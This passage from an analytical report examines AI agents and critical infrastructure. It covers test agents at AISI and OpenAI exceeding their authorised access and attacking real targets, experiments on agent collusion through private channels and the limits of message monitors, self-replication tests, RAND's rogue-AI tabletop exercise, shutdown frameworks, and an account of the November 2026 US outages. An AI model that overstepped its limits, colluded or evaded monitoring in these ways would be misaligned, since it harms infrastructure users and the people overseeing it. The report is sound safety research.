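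Cooperation played a smaller part here than at OpenAI. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left. This is weak evidence for premise 3, but it shows that agents can help one another without running at the same time.

The incident is fairly reassuring on premises 4 and 6. The actions began on 25 July, and a general security alarm went off on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. They could do this easily because the agents were running on AISI's own machines and never tried to break out of them.

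AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the rates are weak evidence of how products that people can buy would behave. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that their targets were real. An agent that thinks it is in a game may be less misaligned than its actions suggest, but it could still harm the people it targets.

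Both incidents involved tasks that were impossible or looked impossible. In a number of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going out of bounds. This explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed. It is still a useful warning to operators, who may set impossible tasks without noticing. During a heatwave, for example, there may be no way to supply every customer and also keep every power line within its limit. A fixed program would report that it had found no solution, while a persistent agent might keep looking for one.

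### Experiments designed to detect collusion

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, built simulated workplaces to measure how often agents would collude under ordinary conditions, which incidents do not show. The agents had to cooperate on transferring hospital patients, allocating software tasks or scheduling meetings. They exchanged messages over several rounds, and then each chose its actions. The simulation scored every outcome, so the researchers could calculate how much a group's choices harmed everyone else.

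They say that a group of agents S colludes to degree Δ if

F(x\*) − F(x_S, x_rest) ≥ Δ

F is the score the whole team is supposed to maximise, x\* is the outcome without collusion, and the second term is the score when the group makes its own choices and the others behave as normal. If a hospital team normally scores 100 but scores 88 when two of its agents coordinate privately, the two are colluding to degree 12. The formula doesn't measure intent, so two agents that were incompetent but not colluding could also meet it.

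A second measure compares regret, which is how far an agent's reward falls short of the most it could have earned by changing only its own action. The group's advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the group's. A language model also rated the agents' messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with those from runs that had only a public one. They tested 19 models, first without telling the agents to collude and then telling them to maximise their joint reward.

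| Change after two agents received a private channel | Not told to collude | Told to maximise their joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models in which the collusion rating of messages rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude even when nobody asks them to, but the count of 11 out of 19 is weak evidence for this. If the private channel made no difference and each model's result were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about 32 per cent of the time, and 15 or more only about 1 per cent of the time. The evidence that models collude when told to is therefore much stronger. This calculation doesn't account for the size of each rise, so it can't rule out unprompted collusion in particular models.

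Some of the unprompted cases also have an innocent explanation. In one example message, an agent tells the other which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. Colleagues who can talk privately often do better than those who cannot, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

Agents that planned to collude often failed to act on their plans, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Other pairs gained an advantage while their messages looked harmless. Across the models, collusion in messages was only weakly correlated with the advantage gained (−0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it). For premise 4, this means a monitor that only reads messages would raise false alarms about some groups and miss others.

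In the hospital simulation, collusion did more damage when it included the agent that controlled the supplies all departments shared. The researchers told groups of agents to damage the overall result even at their own expense. Groups that included this agent caused a shortfall of 0.16 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.04 to 0.09 in normal operation. Groups made up only of departments caused a shortfall of 0.07 to 0.20, depending on the model. The nearest equivalent on a power grid would be the dispatch program, because every power station depends on its instructions. This bears on premise 5, since the number of colluding agents may matter less than whether one of them controls something the rest cannot do without.

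The agents were sometimes bad at colluding. In the software simulation, some claimed authority in order to influence their colleagues. In the worst case, this more than doubled their own regret because they all went for the same attractive task. In the meeting simulation, agents repeated a false claim that a colleague was away all week. The more agents repeated it, the more the others believed it, but this harmed the overall schedule less than the spread of the belief would suggest.

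Reading the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both significantly reduced collusion. Both would be practical within one company, but between a city, a utility and a robotaxi company, no one has the right to read all the messages or keeps the records needed to check the claims in them. The experiments also lasted a single round of decisions and mostly used teams built on one model, so they provide little evidence about agents with different owners that deal with one another for months.

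Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes an older experiment in which several agents work together to cheat targets out of money or sensitive information. The scenario is fraud from the start, so the experiment tests how well agents can carry out a collusive plan, not whether they would think of one. It therefore bears on premise 4 but not premise 2. The lab sorted most of the risks it tested into green, yellow and red zones, but gave collusion no zone because it depends on the surrounding system as well as the model. It reports that newer models had gradually lower safety scores for collusion. All the models date from before July 2025.

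### Collusion without messages

The first research on collusion by software was about pricing. Nobody had to instruct the algorithms at German petrol stations to collude. The algorithms did not state any plans, so the only evidence of collusion was the prices the stations charged.

Economists study a related problem with the Cournot model, in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output sets the price. The model suits electricity well. In an invented example, two power companies have no running costs and the price is 100 minus their combined output. If each maximizes its profit given the other's output, both produce 33.3 units, the price is 33.3 and each earns about 1,111. If both cut output to 25 units, the price rises to 50 and each earns 1,250. But if one company produces 25 units, the other can earn about 1,406 by producing 37.5. Both will therefore keep output low only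 if each expects the other to retaliate against cheating, which they can learn to expect by watching the price.

Language models have behaved similarly in simulated markets of this kind. In *Strategic collusion of LLM agents* (2024), which Nakamura and colleagues cite, Lin and colleagues had models compete in Cournot markets with several products. The models came to divide the products among themselves without being told to collude.

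This is more directly relevant to premises 3 and 4 than the messages at OpenAI are, because separately owned systems in infrastructure can already observe prices. In the example above, collusion also cuts the supply of electricity by a quarter. Customers would pay more on an ordinary day, and some might lose their air conditioning in a heatwave with no spare generation. The harm would be a side effect of profit-seeking, and regulators already look for the same behaviour when people do it.

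### Reach into physical systems

In all these cases the agents acted on computers, data or simulated markets. For people to be hurt by failing infrastructure, agents would also have to affect operational technology. Most of the evidence on this concerns people who use AI as a tool.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, attackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. They seriously compromised the utility's office computers but failed to reach the systems that control the water. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that the attackers had no earlier experience with operational technology. Both reports rely on Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial systems and so has an interest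 in the threat. In its account, AI probably got the inexperienced attackers further than they would have got alone, but the separation between office and control systems held, which counts against premise 5 in this instance.

Defenders have used the same abilities. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude reproduce known kinds of attack on a working model of a water treatment plant. According to Anthropic, the laboratory estimates that this took three hours instead of several weeks. The laboratory's researchers chose the target and supplied some of the tools in advance, so the exercise measured how much AI speeds up experts.

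A single-controller takeover would require an AI system to spread copies of itself to computers that its developer does not control. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, considers this completely unrealistic for now, because the most capable models need huge data centres and few places could host them. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, says an agent could rent the computing power it needs from a cloud company that doesn't know its customer is an AI system. Gulf News reports all three views.

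Shanghai AI Lab tested whether agents could set up working copies of themselves on other machines without supervision. In 2025, most models stayed in the lab's green zone, but some reasoning models reached its yellow zone, which is meant as an early warning. The study's models ranged from ones small enough to run on a single good computer to very large ones. Thickstun's objection is weak when applied to copies of a small model, but a small model would also be less able to take control of a power grid and keep it.

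## How governments have rehearsed the scenario, and what would limit the damage

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and AISI could stop their test agents by switching off computers that the public did not depend on. AI agents running a city's water and power would be harder to stop, because switching them off could hurt people. Current and former US officials have practiced deciding whether to do that in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025.

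### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In each run of the exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Each player spoke for one department but did not have to imitate any real office-holder.

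In the first turn, set in late 2025 or early 2026, a cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to advise the president on how to respond, what to shut down and how to prevent another attack.

The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and they are undermining economies and armed forces. The agents don't communicate with anyone, and nobody knows their goals.

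The main finding is that the right response depends on attribution (establishing who or what caused the attack). If China was responsible, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the system spread further. The first response conflicts with the other two, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

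If the United States blamed China for something AI agents had done, it would lose the partner it most needed while the agents kept spreading. If it mistook a Chinese attack for an AI accident, it might share its defensive plans with the attacker. Players in every run therefore wanted a way to trace AI attacks quickly, and some also wanted a way to tell a deliberate attack from an accident. They noted that most of the experts work for AI companies and that whoever runs the affected networks would own much of the evidence.

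Players also looked for steps that would be right whatever the cause, which they called "no-regret" responses. They named three:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as communications
- isolating data centres that might be compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

The first and third are mostly preparation, so they would do little harm if the suspicion proved wrong. The second could do a lot of harm, because a data centre may also hold a hospital's records or run a utility's outage system.

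In the second turn, players wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In every run they also wanted a channel to Beijing that existed before the crisis. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree on what civilians should do. Some players thought people might have to destroy machines that could become dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck equipment needed for the recovery. In every run, some players wanted to keep developing AI for cyberdefence during the crisis, which would be difficult if the government was also shutting down data centres.

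### What a tabletop exercise can show

An exercise like this is good at revealing what decision-makers don't know. When players wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure, they had no list of it, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. The missing list matters even if AI systems never attack anyone, because a hostile state could also make it necessary to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure.

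The exercise cannot show how likely the scenario is, because RAND wrote the AI capabilities into it. By the second turn, most of the six premises of the argument for deliberate coordination already hold, and players face only the last one, whether people can regain control in time. Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasise loss of control because the harm could be very large, although it is unclear how it would come about. The period in which they set the scenario has passed without such an attack.

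The exercise did not test the players' decisions either, because RAND wrote the second turn in advance. A shutdown that might have contained the agents in the first turn made no difference to what happened next. The script also gave players a firm attribution after a week, while real investigators might wait much longer or never get one.

Smith and colleagues also alternate between describing many agents and a single rogue agent. The difference would matter in a real response, because officials could try to turn colluding systems against one another but not copies under one controller.

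Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of those took part in the same run. Another run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The results are therefore better evidence of what policy analysts think than of what a cabinet would do. RAND started the project itself and paid for it from its own income and donations, some from funders known for their concern about AI risk. It says donors have no influence over its findings.

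Robot Insurgency is one of many such exercises. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants also struggled to decide what had happened. They had not agreed in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. RAND ran both sets of exercises, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent result would be.

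China has been planning for AI emergencies too. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. A national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. The guide suggests that American officials looking for a Chinese counterpart would find people who had thought about AI emergencies, although it is not a plan for a failing power grid.

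### The shutdown problem

In all four runs, players doubted that the United States could switch off everything that might be compromised, which is the obvious response to the attack on Los Angeles. They also knew that doing so would itself cause serious harm, but they had no estimate of how much. For example, a water company that shuts down its pumps to protect them from an attacker also cuts off its customers' water.

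Players therefore preferred to shut down only the riskiest systems. To do that, officials would need an inventory of the vehicles, robots and controllers in use that showed which ones were vulnerable. They would also need the authority to order a shutdown, or the cooperation of the companies that make and run the equipment, some of which are abroad. The equipment would need an off switch that still worked after an intruder had taken over its software, and some players concluded that the switch would have to be a physical part of the machine. Players rated the government's current ability to carry out such shutdowns as poor.

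An example with invented numbers shows how much an inventory helps. Suppose a region has 1,000 connected control systems and rogue agents have taken over 50 of them. Each compromised system does 10 units of harm a day while running, and switching off any system, compromised or not, does 1 unit a day. Officials have a test that detects 90 per cent of the compromised systems but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, so they switch off 140 systems and leave five compromised ones running. The last column assumes that every owner has a fallback, such as a fixed timing plan or a hand-operated pump, that cuts the harm of switching off by four-fifths.

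| Response | Daily harm without a fallback | Daily harm with a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything running | 500 | 500 |
| Switch off everything | 1,000 | 200 |
| Switch off what the test flags | 190 | 78 |
| Switch off exactly the 50 compromised systems | 50 | 10 |

Switching off everything does twice as much harm as doing nothing if there is no fallback, but less than half as much if there is one. A general shutdown with a fallback is almost as good as a selective shutdown without one. This matters because an operator can install a fallback years in advance without knowing who will attack, whereas the test has to work on the day of the attack. The example probably understates the harm of a general shutdown, since a thousand junctions without working signals are much more than a thousand times as bad as one.

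A shutdown switch can also be dangerous. Players who discussed the idea raised concerns about security and civil rights. Anyone who gained access to a government's switch could also stop every robotaxi in a city at once. Even a legitimate order could do harm if the cars stopped where they were, as some did in San Francisco, instead of pulling over and parking.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses to a rogue AI system that has spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight it. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer considers a complete shutdown of the world's networks particularly difficult and is unsure whether one of the proposed AI tools could compete with a rogue system. The pulse and the shutdown would also cut communications that hospitals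 and repair crews need.

### Deciding when to shut down

Gruetzemacher's response framework sorts shutdowns into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 measures stay within one facility, such as a company isolating its own data centre. Class 1 measures restrict infrastructure more widely, such as by cutting network connections or recalling a fleet of robots. In Class 2, governments shut down power or production on a large scale, which Gruetzemacher expects would affect the food, water and medical care of billions of people. The second turn of Robot Insurgency would probably justify Class 1 and might tempt a government to consider Class 2.

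He proposes that a government use each class of measure only once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the measure would. If an emergency shutdown would itself kill 1,000 people, officials would wait until the incident had killed about that many. If the incident ended at 26 deaths, they would have avoided a response far worse than the incident itself. If it continued and they ordered the shutdown, about 2,000 people would die in total, compared with 1,000 if they had acted at once.

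The rule therefore never leads to more than about twice as many deaths as the best decision in hindsight, which is a reasonable guarantee when nobody can forecast the incident. But this holds only if deaths rise gradually, someone counts them promptly, and the shutdown still works after the wait. The last condition is doubtful for AI agents that are spreading. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

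Somani and colleagues also found that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments depend heavily on AI developers to detect such incidents, and independent evaluators do little to check the developers' work. Among other measures, the researchers recommend that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and protect employees who report dangers, and that developers regularly practise their procedures for raising the alarm. Better reporting would mainly help with incidents that start at an AI company. A utility would probably be the first to notice trouble that started in its own software.

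Someone must also have the power to act on the warning. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says the US government's AI Action Plan leaves questions about this unanswered. CNAS argues that the government must be able to detect AI risks, adapt its policies to them quickly and contain serious incidents.

Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, so that officials would not have to make a decision in the moment. He cites the rules that halt stock trading in a crash and the relays that disconnect parts of a power grid. The grid is an awkward example, because relays both spread the 2003 blackout and helped to stop it. He also wants a circuit breaker to disconnect by default if someone tampers with it. That makes sense for a data centre, but a hospital's power line should fall back on simple automation that keeps the current flowing.

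He also acknowledges that his framework prescribes different responses to accidents and to hostile AI systems without explaining how to tell them apart during an incident. The players in RAND's exercise faced the same problem in the first turn.

### What would limit the damage

Several safeguards would reduce the harm in Los Angeles no matter who caused it. Most are ordinary engineering, and how much each helps depends on the kind of infrastructure.

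Manual operation works best for systems with a few large sites. At a waterworks, an operator can switch the dosing pump to manual and keep the water safe if she knows how and has readings she can trust. Readings that come through the compromised software may be false, so CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. Traffic signals are harder to run by hand because there are so many of them. In a city with 4,000 signalled junctions, posting two police officers at each one in three shifts would take 24,000 officers a day, so most junctions would have to flash red or run on a fixed timing plan.

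Separate safety interlocks would protect equipment that can take months to replace, such as large transformers, but they would not prevent gridlock or a blackout. With that equipment intact, a blackout could last days rather than months.

Gruetzemacher would add stronger physical controls. Large power stations and grids would keep a manual shutdown switch that no intruder could bypass over a network, and two people would have to authorise a restart. Autonomous robots would have hardware that stopped them unless a system under human control regularly renewed their permission to run. The permission requirement would stop a rogue fleet, but if the renewal system broke down, every robot that relied on it would stop too, including any delivering medicine.

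Network separation protects water and power systems better than it protects vehicles. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that plants send data out to AI systems without giving those systems a permanent connection back in. An intruder in the office network could then read data about the pumps but would have no route to them. Separation kept attackers away from the controls at the Mexican water utility in much the same way. A robotaxi company can't separate its cars so completely, because it has to send them software updates and answer their requests for help.

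Buying from several suppliers makes a total failure less likely and selective shutdown easier. Officials who don't know which signals are compromised may still know which manufacturer's signals are malfunctioning, and can switch off only those. But the city then needs a longer inventory and staff who can run more kinds of equipment.

None of these measures works well if people cannot talk to one another. In one run of the exercise, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need a separate channel they could trust. Local responders would need one too. A control centre that has lost its links to the substations must still reach the crews it has sent there, and the city, the utility and the robotaxi company need to compare records. A backup that uses the same telephone company or cloud service as the main system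 may fail too.

Gruetzemacher points out that lifting containment measures during recovery puts everyone back where they started if the agents are still present. He recommends bringing systems back in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them. Power grids also have to restart in a certain order, because most large power stations need outside electricity to start. Operators begin with the few that don't and gradually reconnect the others. They need to practise this without their usual computers, and they need copies of their software made before the attack.

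Players in every run also wanted backups for services such as finance, food and healthcare. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know that people can survive it, so stores of food and medicine make containment more credible. He adds that this might deter a hostile AI system from trying to take control. Deterrence is the most speculative benefit, because it works only on a system that weighs its chances and believes the threat, but the food would be useful in any long blackout.

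### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Companies that provide such systems will have to manage their risks, keep logs, and design them so that a person can oversee and stop them. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, though other safety and cybersecurity laws apply in the meantime. The postponed duties would cover AI that runs traffic signals if its failure could endanger people, but probably not software that only suggests better timing to an engineer. Cars come under separate vehicle rules.

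Loss of control also appears in newer rules for AI developers. Stix and colleagues list California's Senate Bill 53 and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Such rules could make the models that utilities buy safer, but they do not require a water company to keep a manual pump or train anyone to use it.

The most detailed advice on AI in operational technology is voluntary guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published jointly on 3 December 2025. The agencies advise operators to limit how far AI controls equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. Human involvement works only if there are enough people to keep up, as the backlog at Waymo showed. The agencies also advise operators to decide in advance how poorly an AI system must perform before they switch to a non-AI system, and to include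 ways to bypass or replace the AI system in their emergency plans.

Several of the agencies' recommendations would supply what the players in RAND's exercise lacked. The agencies advise operators to keep an inventory of their AI components and everything that relies on them, and to sign contracts that require vendors to disclose where the AI models run and let the operator switch AI features off. They also advise recording AI actions under a separate identity from staff and other machines. If the Los Angeles utilities in the exercise had done this, and the attackers had not altered the logs, investigators could have seen within hours whether the utilities' own AI systems had issued the commands.

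## Whether AI caused the United States outages of November 2026

Over five days in November 2026, Microsoft's email service broke down, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped nearly all departures, and a large bank and an airline had computer trouble. American officials had to explain the failures while the public was already guessing at the cause. The secretary of homeland security suggested on television that AI might be responsible.

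### Four disruptions in five days

Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, failed at 16:20 UTC on 12 November and stayed down for almost 24 hours. In Britain, the failure disrupted urgent referrals, including some for cancer, and led hospitals to cancel some operations, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Of the four disruptions, this one probably came closest to harming people.

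At about 3.30 p.m. Eastern time the next day, radio links and radar feeds became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. The FAA stopped departures nationwide from 3.54 to 8.15 p.m., the longest such halt since September 2001. All of the more than 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked, and the failure did not affect the collision-avoidance equipment on board, as TechRadar's *Two HPE Juniper routers were reportedly behind the FAA nationwide ground stop* notes. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day by the FAA's count, and MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* adds that the ground stop did not cause all of the cancellations.

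On 16 November, a claim spread online that four big American banks had crashed at once. Only JPMorgan Chase had confirmed a fault, a software bug that slowed its transactions. Customers of other banks saw delays when sending money to Chase customers or receiving it from them. IBTimes UK's *Chase Bank Outage* links the four-bank story to Downdetector, a website that counts users' complaints but cannot identify whose system has failed.

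The same afternoon, some United Airlines crews could not get the final aircraft weights that pilots need to calculate a safe take-off. The problem lasted about an hour and 40 minutes and did not affect flights already in the air, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Bank and United Airlines outages extend a string of infrastructure disruptions*.

### Why people suspected AI

On 10 November, three days before the ground stop, the FAA extended an AI-assisted planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) to the airspace of all 22 centres. Officials say the $875 million system combines data on weather, flight paths and staffing to help specialists find and fix problems, according to The New Republic's *Markwayne Mullin’s Strategy for FAA Mess Is to Push Wild Theories*. Only four months before the ground stop, OpenAI's test agents had attacked Hugging Face.

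Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* that SMART is an advisory system with no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that show controllers where aircraft are. A bad recommendation could delay flights but could not cut off a controller's radio. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said on the evening of the ground stop that there was "no possible way" SMART had affected what happened.

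Duffy said this before anyone knew the cause, and his department had just expanded the tool, so sceptics had some reason to wait for more evidence. The repair was better evidence, because the network became stable after L3Harris, the contractor that owns and runs the FAA's telecommunications network, blocked two remote sites. That would be hard to explain if SMART had been causing the trouble.

### What Mullin said

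Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, told reporters on 13 November that investigators had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of interference by AI. Three days later, when Sean Hannity of Fox News asked him about the outages, Mullin said that CISA, the cybersecurity agency in his department, had told him the incidents were "all individually unrelated". He said he was 98 per cent certain that they were not a cyberattack, but did not explain the number.

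Mullin then passed on a theory from "one guy that's very smart with tech", whom he would not name but said was not Elon Musk. On this theory, organisations had installed programs that write code and fix themselves, and each fix forced other changes until older systems could not keep up. Mullin called the technology "SI", for superintelligence, which is the Trump administration's term for AI. He said the theory "kind of makes sense to me", but IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) notes that he identified no particular program and did not establish that one had caused any of the outages.

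Some reports made the claim sound firmer than it was. Hindustan Times used the word "likely" in its headline, *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026). Outlets also disagreed about who said "I believe that it's the SI". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware*, attributes the words to Mullin, while Hindustan Times reports that he was quoting his contact. Either way, Mullin was repeating a guess he found plausible.

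Mullin described a cascade inside each organisation, in which one automatic change sets off others. He did not claim that AI systems were colluding, and the programs in his account have no joint aim and do not communicate. If the same kind of tool had caused several of the outages, they would have had something in common, which seems to conflict with calling them unrelated. Both could be true if each organisation had installed its own tool and broken its own systems. Nor did he describe a loss of control, since people had all four services running again within two days.

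AI could conceivably have caused the outages, because a program that changes live software could break things faster than staff could work out what it had done. Investigators can test this theory by checking whether records from just before each failure show a change made by an AI system.

Most of the replies were about the lack of evidence. Ted Lieu, a congressman who studied computer science, wrote that the cause might be AI, ordinary bugs or old equipment, and asked for facts first. Ryan Goodman, a former special counsel at the Department of Defense, asked how anyone could feel safer after listening to Mullin. Kris Beevers, who runs the network management company NetBox Labs, said "There is no conspiracy here" in IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages*, but he thought AI was adding to the strain on network operators, who already have to change ageing infrastructure faster than before. His claim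 is milder than Mullin's and easier to believe, though nobody has tied it to any of these four outages.

### What investigators found

Microsoft traced its failure to a defect in a fix that it began installing on its gateway servers in July. The defect had no noticeable effect for over three months, and tests had missed it because they used older machines and different traffic. On 12 November, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings service, onto the servers that also handled email. About 14 per cent of the servers' capacity was already offline. Under the heavier load, the defect made servers freeze, their traffic moved to the remaining ones, and those froze too. More than 80 per cent stopped responding in less than two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. The same kind of cascade spread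 along Ohio's power lines in 2003.

Microsoft also ruled out AI tools as a cause, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The company sells such tools, so its denial alone would be weak evidence. But the rest of its account is detailed and fully explains the outage without involving an AI system.

The FAA's trouble began at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris was replacing an old copper line with fibre and installing a new Juniper Networks router. When the new router came on, both it and a similar one, about three weeks old, at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, began to flood the network, as Duffy described in IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*. The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. Modern equipment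 could handle that easily, but some of the FAA's routers were about 25 years old.

L3Harris said on 30 November that two types of router had proved incompatible, that a recent change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse, and that the result was a flood of messages. WPXI (2026) noted that the company had not explained why this router caused so much trouble when 68 others of the same model were already running.

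Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress a fuller account on 1 December, which FedScoop quoted in *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A technician had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. When he came back on 13 November, a fault he didn't know about in the fibre line kept the router from configuring itself properly. He "ultimately forced it through", and the router sent a flood of signals over a backup copper line.

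The next day Duffy told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and created a "loop of data", according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*. A loop can greatly multiply traffic. If each trip around the loop doubled the number of messages (a rate invented for illustration), one message would become about 1,000 after ten trips and about a million after 20.

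Cisco, which made the older routers, blamed the position of the new ones. It said L3Harris had switched on a broadcasting feature in them that belongs at the centre of a network, not at its edge, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. That might explain why other routers of the same model had no problems, if L3Harris had set those up differently. Juniper's owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, says its routers "did not fail" and worked as the installer had configured them.

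Each company places the fault elsewhere, and in December the FAA still described its analysis as preliminary. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate. But the dispute is about a fibre line, a router's settings and the people who installed it. L3Harris has not mentioned an AI system, though it would have had an obvious reason to do so if one had interfered with its network.

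The FAA's equipment had also failed like this before. In November 2009, a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor disrupted air traffic and delayed or cancelled hundreds of flights. In January 2023, the system that warns pilots of hazards failed, and flights stopped nationwide. People feared a cyberattack then too, until the FAA found that contract workers had deleted critical files, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

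Much less is publicly known about the failures of 16 November. Chase has not said what triggered its bug. United had not confirmed a cause when FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Tech outages resolved, but 4 disruptions in 5 days raise concerns* reported on the outages the next day. Mullin's theory is hardest to rule out for these two failures, but only because there is so little evidence to check it against.

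### Shared cause, communication and adaptation

On the first of the three tests set out earlier, nobody has found a cause that the four organisations shared. Within the FAA there was a shared cause, because all 17 centres relied on the same telecommunications network. The two sites that flooded it together had the same make of router, though they might have looked coordinated to someone watching that afternoon.

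There is no sign that the four organisations' systems exchanged anything that could have spread a fault between them. The FAA's routers were sending one another far too many messages, but these were attempts to connect, which routers make without having any aim.

The adaptation test is easy to apply to the FAA outage, because the network stabilised once L3Harris had blocked the two sites, and the flood did not restart from elsewhere. Microsoft's outage is harder to judge, because servers that engineers brought back soon froze again. A backlog of waiting traffic hit each server as it returned, so the servers' ordinary work explains the relapse, though it could have looked like resistance. Engineers dealt with this by repairing servers in groups and restoring the traffic gradually.

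Whether four disruptions in five days are too many for chance depends on how common such disruptions are. Suppose that outages big enough for the national news happen independently, at an average of 26 a year (also an invented figure). Three or more others would then follow an outage within five days about once every seven years. At an average of 52 a year, this would happen nearly twice a year. People were also looking for a pattern by 16 November, and a 100-minute problem at one airline would probably have received little attention in an ordinary week.

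### The seven indicators

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has a more formal way to track loss of control, borrowed from intelligence agencies, which watch for signs of an approaching attack. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven indicators, which are worrying kinds of AI behaviour. An indication is documented evidence that one of these behaviours has occurred. Warning levels run from 0, for normal operation, to 5, when control has fundamentally broken down and corrections no longer work.

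In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology applied the scheme to three sets of incidents from that summer. Two were the attack on Hugging Face and the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests. In the third, Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during six test runs, and that code from one model had run on 15 computers belonging to people with no connection to the test. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates the incidents at Level 2, which covers isolated incidents outside the laboratory or several research findings that point to the same indicator.

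The table compares IST's findings for the summer with the nearest resemblance in the November outages.

| Indicator | Meaning | Summer incidents, according to IST | Nearest resemblance in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing a misaligned goal while seeming aligned | Present, but not tied to one case | None reported |
| Manipulation | Exploiting people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get round human control | AISI | None reported |
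| Deception | Causing people to believe something false | AISI | Duffy's complaint that L3Harris withheld logs, which concerns people |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Not listed | Microsoft's servers freezing again after engineers restored them |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Getting access or other resources beyond what is allowed | All three | Routers flooding the network with connection attempts |
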